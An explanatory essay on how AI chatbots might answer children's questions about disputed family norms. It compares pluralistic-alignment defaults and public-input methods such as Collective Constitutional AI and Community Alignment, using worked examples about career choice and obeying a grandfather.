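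A false alarm can do serious harm. Officials might question a child who had been describing a film, or a father might punish his son for the visit. The boy might also decide never to tell anyone anything again. If trained reviewers kept 95% of the correct alarms and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 855 correct alarms and about 500 false ones would remain, so nearly two thirds would be correct. But 145 endangered children would still get no call, so the model can't rely on the alarm system alone to protect them.

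Asking a child if they are safe does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, so the model can ask, and mention a helpline, on much weaker evidence than anyone would need to call the police. If the boy says he was joking, the model can accept that, tell him he can bring it up again, and go back to helping with his homework.

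## What should the model say when the family's norms are unknown or disputed?

Few parents will have told a chatbot anything about how they raise their child. When they haven't, and the question doesn't involve the welfare floor, the model has to fall back on the company's default. The company has at least five options. The model could take the same approach with every child, follow the majority norm in the child's country, set out several reasonable views, refer the child to the family, or help the child think the question through without giving a verdict.

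### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want AI to serve people with conflicting values call their aim pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three forms of it.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Developers can still rule out unsafe answers. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a religion or a culture. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

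Setting out several views is Overton pluralism. Following the local majority means steering a steerable model by country, which risks stereotyping. A universal approach isn't pluralist in any of these senses. Referral doesn't fit the scheme well, and neither does supporting the child's reasoning, because the scheme classifies models by the answers they give and both of these defaults leave the answer to someone else.

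None of the five defaults is distributional. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the distributional target as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

In words, the probability that the model gives answer y to question x should be close to the share of people in group g who would give it. This is useful for trying out a survey or predicting how parents might react to a new product. It works poorly for answering a single child's question, because the child reads only one reply from the distribution.

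If 60% of adults in a country would tell a nine-year-old to obey his grandfather even when his grandfather is wrong, and 40% would not, a model that matched the adults' answers would tell him to obey six times in ten. If the boy asked on three evenings, he would have a 72% chance of hearing both answers, though nobody in his family had changed their mind. If one adult in 50 would add that a grandfather may beat a boy for arguing, about one in 50 of the model's replies would include that too. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that harmful opinions can get through in this way and suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers, but the boy could still get answers that contradict each other.

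A model can also match a population's overall preferences while making large errors about the groups within it. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer the same option. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the whole population perfectly. A company could therefore report that its model reflects Indian parents even if it gave city children the answers of village families and village children the answers of city families.

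### Medicine or art

A thirteen-year-old writes, "My parents want me to be a doctor but I want to do art. What should I do?" Each default would produce a different kind of reply.

| Default | What she might read |
|---|---|
| One universal approach | "You're the one who will do the job, so your own interests should come first. Tell your parents calmly how much art means to you." |
| Local majority's norm | "Most families here want a secure profession for their children. Work towards medicine, and keep art as a hobby." |
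| Several reasonable views | "Some people would choose the work they love. Others would put a secure job first, or feel they owe it to their parents to try. Some jobs use both, like medical illustration." |
| Referral to the family | "That's a big decision for you and your parents. Could you find a quiet time to talk to them?" |
| Support for her reasoning | "What do you enjoy most about art? What do you think your parents hope medicine will give you? You don't have to decide at 13, so which school subjects would keep both possible?" |

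The universal reply here favours personal choice, as current models mostly do when adults describe family disputes, but a company could also write one that favours parents. The main advantage of a universal reply is that parents can find out in advance what their children will hear. Its weakness is that it treats all families alike, so a girl whose parents would accept art school after one good conversation gets the same advice as one whose family sold land to pay for her education.

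A model that follows the local majority would often have to guess what the majority thinks. The World Values Survey has questions about obedience and hard work but not about art school, so the model would probably rely on the country's reputation instead.

Presenting several views suits a thirteen-year-old fairly well, since she can compare them and see that her parents have reasons for theirs. But someone must decide which views are reasonable and which comes first. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, where a model presents a weak claim as the equal of a strong one. If she asks whether artists can earn a living, she needs figures rather than two opinions. Researchers also know little about how well models cover the views within one society. Of the 29 papers that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria, only four examined whether a model covers the range of views people hold, and none did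 so for a particular country or social group.

A child who disagrees with her parents has probably heard their opinion already, and may be asking a chatbot because the last conversation with them went badly. Rather than referring her back to them, the model would help more by suggesting someone new, such as an art teacher or an older cousin, and helping her work out what to say.

Supporting her reasoning works best at this age. It helps her act on values she holds (volition) without encouraging her to leave her parents out of the decision (independence). It also fits OpenAI's stated aim of helping teenagers "think critically" with ChatGPT for Teens. But asking what her parents hope for assumes that they mean well, and asking how to keep both options open steers her towards delay. If she keeps asking what the model thinks, another question will only annoy her, so the model could instead tell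 her what medical and art schools require and how late people can switch.

The right reply depends on the child's age. A nine-year-old who says the same thing has years before any decision, and "You can like both. What have you been drawing?" may be enough. A seventeen-year-old whose application is due on Friday can't keep both options open for long. She needs to know the deadlines and costs, whether she could wait a year, and what she would do if her parents refused to pay.

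### "Do I have to obey Grandpa even when he's wrong?"

When a nine-year-old asks whether his grandfather is wrong, the model doesn't know the most important fact, which is what his grandfather said. He may have been wrong about the capital of Australia, in which case the model can simply give the right answer. He may have set a bedtime that the boy thinks is unfair. Or he may have been drinking and told the boy to get into the car.

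A universal reply might be, "No. Grown-ups make mistakes, and you can tell him so politely." Following this advice would cause no trouble in some homes but would get the boy punished in others. He might also take it as permission to let go of Grandpa's hand beside a busy road, since nine-year-olds are often sure that an adult is wrong.

If the model followed the local majority's norm, it might say, "Yes. Children here do what their grandfather says, even when they disagree." This answer is worse because "even when they disagree" also applies to the car.

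A reply with several views might be: "Some families think children should obey first and ask about it later. Others think you can say no if you have a good reason." The boy may ask which is right, or pick the one he likes. A younger child might miss the words "some families think" and hear two contradictory instructions. These worries are plausible, but no published study seems to have tested whether several views confuse a young child. Many children already hear different rules from their mother and their grandfather, though.

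A model that refers the child to his parents would say, "Ask your mum or dad what they want you to do." This may be the best of the five answers if the argument is about bedtime, because his parents know the house rules. It fails if Grandpa is raising him, if his mother is afraid of Grandpa, or if somebody in the family is hurting him. Some products also handle referrals badly. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) describes a test of 25 chatbots in 75 simulated conversations with adolescents in crisis, in which companion chatbots were worse than general ones at pointing the adolescents to help and at escalating. Those conversations concerned self-harm, sexual assault and drugs, not quarrels with grandparents, but they show that a company has to test its referrals.

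To support the boy's reasoning and get the missing fact, the model could ask, "What did Grandpa say, and why do you think it was wrong?" But if he is about to get into that car, the model also needs to tell him not to.

A better reply for a nine-year-old would combine several defaults:

> "If he wants you to do something that could hurt you or someone else, or to keep a secret that worries you, you don't have to do it. Tell another grown-up you trust. If it's an everyday thing, like turning off the TV, you can do it and still tell him kindly what you think. What did he get wrong?"

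The part about danger is the same for every child. The advice on everyday matters leans towards doing as Grandpa says, while allowing the boy to disagree aloud. Most families could probably accept this, though a strict family might dislike his speaking up and one that treats children as equals might dislike his giving in.

For a five-year-old, the model should reduce its answer to one simple rule, such as "If it hurts or feels scary, tell Mummy or your teacher." A fifteen-year-old can handle several views and the reasons for them, including the Confucian idea that a good son sometimes argues with his father. If the model can't tell how old the child is, it should start with the rule about danger, which a teenager can skip but a small child may need.

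### Asking the public

At present, the company usually chooses between these defaults. One alternative is to ask the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI should follow principles that people widely consider fair. People who disagree about a principle may still accept it if a fair process produced it.

Huang and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates and irrelevant or offensive material. Software sorted the voters into two groups, placing people with similar opinions together. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed. Statements scoring above about 0.72 went into a "constitution",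 a written list of principles for training a model.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written for Claude. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and did about equally well in language and maths.

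*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring offers some protection, since a statement can't pass unless at least 72% of each group agrees with it. But a minority too small to form its own opinion group can still lose every vote.

The scoring can also leave the constitution without a rule on a disputed parenting question. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of the other want a chatbot to tell children to obey their grandparents. That rule would score 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3), and the opposite rule, with 20% and 70% support, would score 0.14. Both would be dropped, so the constitution would not cover the boy's question. Huang and colleagues also left the model to weigh conflicting principles, such as respecting elders and being honest.

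Public input may be more useful for deciding what role a chatbot should have than whether a child must obey. Two neighbours who disagree about obedience could agree that a company's product shouldn't settle the matter for their children. The experiment gives this some support. Participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave, and the model trained on their rules matched Americans' political opinions slightly less closely than the other model did. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants seem to have wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shares their views. But impartiality is a general principle, and the neighbours might still disagree about what an impartial answer to the boy would be.

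In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to sensitive questions. An AI model ranked the same replies using OpenAI's written rules, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. All participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI accepts that on some matters "no single default will satisfy everyone", and says future work could define several defaults.

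The participants also wrote down what they wanted from each reply. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these notes into about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions. Many of the criteria conflicted. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for Islamic context. The researchers also made a short, consistent list of criteria for each question. The list for the polygyny question required a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but left out Islam. The researchers acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

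They then tested how well the criteria predicted people's preferences among new replies. Scores based on the criteria agreed with the crowd's combined ranking in about three quarters of comparisons, but with an individual's choice in only a little over 60%, where guessing would give 50%. So even criteria that summarize a crowd's preferences well are a weak guide to what one parent wants.

### Asking people in more countries

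A company could also collect preferences on a larger scale. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People chose between replies written to reflect different values, such as a religious and a secular response to someone grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English replies of 21 models tended to express secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

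This limits what a model can learn from raters' feedback. In 60% to 80% of cases, a model's four replies included no traditional one, or none that stressed security. A rater who would have told the boy to respect his grandmother can't express that preference if all four replies tell him it's okay to cry.

When the researchers asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It could help developers train a model that can give more than one kind of answer. But the dataset includes no African or East Asian country, so it can't show what parents in Nigeria or China would prefer, and it doesn't settle which preferences should shape a model's replies to children.

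### When machines negotiate for cultures

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, propose letting AI agents work out a compromise. They trained eight agents, each on synthetic answers based on one country's responses to the World Values Survey. The agents then negotiated in pairs. Each scored points for staying close to its original position, for moving closer to the other agent's, and for saying something new. They stopped when they reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent could improve its score by changing only its own position.

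Across seven pairs of countries, the method scored 84% for "acceptance", compared with 41% for an ordinary debate between agents and 39% when each agent only revised its own answer. "Acceptance" here is the share of topics on which the two agents became closer in how predictable each found the other's words. It does not measure whether people accept the result.

One of the negotiations is directly relevant to the girl who wants to do art. Its question was whether parents in societies that value group harmony should have "full control" over a child's education, career and relationships. After two rounds, the "English-Speaking" agent's position was that parents should not have full control, and that children should become independent thinkers who respect family norms. The "African-Islamic" agent's position was that parents should have significant influence, tempered by the child's own hopes.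 Few people would object to either position, and neither resolves what the girl should do if her parents won't pay for art school.

The compromise also favored the English-speaking agent, which began with all its weight on personal autonomy and ended with 67% there, while the other agent's weight on family decisions fell from 100% to 23%. This is only one example, and the researchers report more balanced results overall, but it counts against a method meant to stop Western values from dominating.

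It is also unclear whom the agents represent. The "African-Islamic" agent learned only from Iraqi answers, so no African took part even indirectly. When the researchers gave the agents Hofstede's questionnaire, the Iraqi agent scored 97 for individualism, the American one 50 and the Danish one −13, although Hofstede's own survey ranked the United States as the most individualist country. Human annotators helped to select and sort the topics, but the paper doesn't report that anyone asked parents or children in Iraq or the United States what they thought of the agreement on upbringing.

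### Where the children are

Huang and colleagues recruited only adults, and none of the other projects set out to learn what children want. Companies may not know how to ask them. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) describes a July 2026 workshop with 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. Participants were unsure when and how to involve children, and whether caregivers or synthetic data could take their place. Caregivers can't speak for a child in the cases above, where the child disagrees with them, and synthetic data would probably reproduce the biases of the model that generated it.

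Children as young as seven can help decide how an AI should behave. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 76 American children aged seven to nine design AI versions of their own toys. Of the 71 whose designs could be analysed, 58% wanted rules about civility, such as not being mean or saying bad words, and 38% wanted the toy not to hurt people. Some also wanted it to tell the truth. When a toy misbehaved, the children usually corrected it in conversation, and few went back to change its settings. The children all came from one school district and had help from teachers and word lists. They were deciding how a toy should treat people, and were not asked whether it should tell a child to obey.

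Asking young people about that would be harder. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) notes that studies of young people often need a parent's consent, so those at highest risk are the least likely to take part. A father who demands obedience, for example, may well refuse to let his son join a study of it. The paper also notes that children may hold back if they doubt their answers will stay private. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) warns that without such studies, companies may design for how they imagine young people behave.

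A company could start by showing replies like those above to children, parents and grandparents in each place where it sells the product. It should interview the children separately and have local researchers run the sessions. Adults could say which replies they would object to, and children could say what they would do after reading each one. If a nine-year-old reads the reply about Grandpa and still doesn't know whether to get into the car, the company needs to rewrite the reply, even if every adult approves of it.
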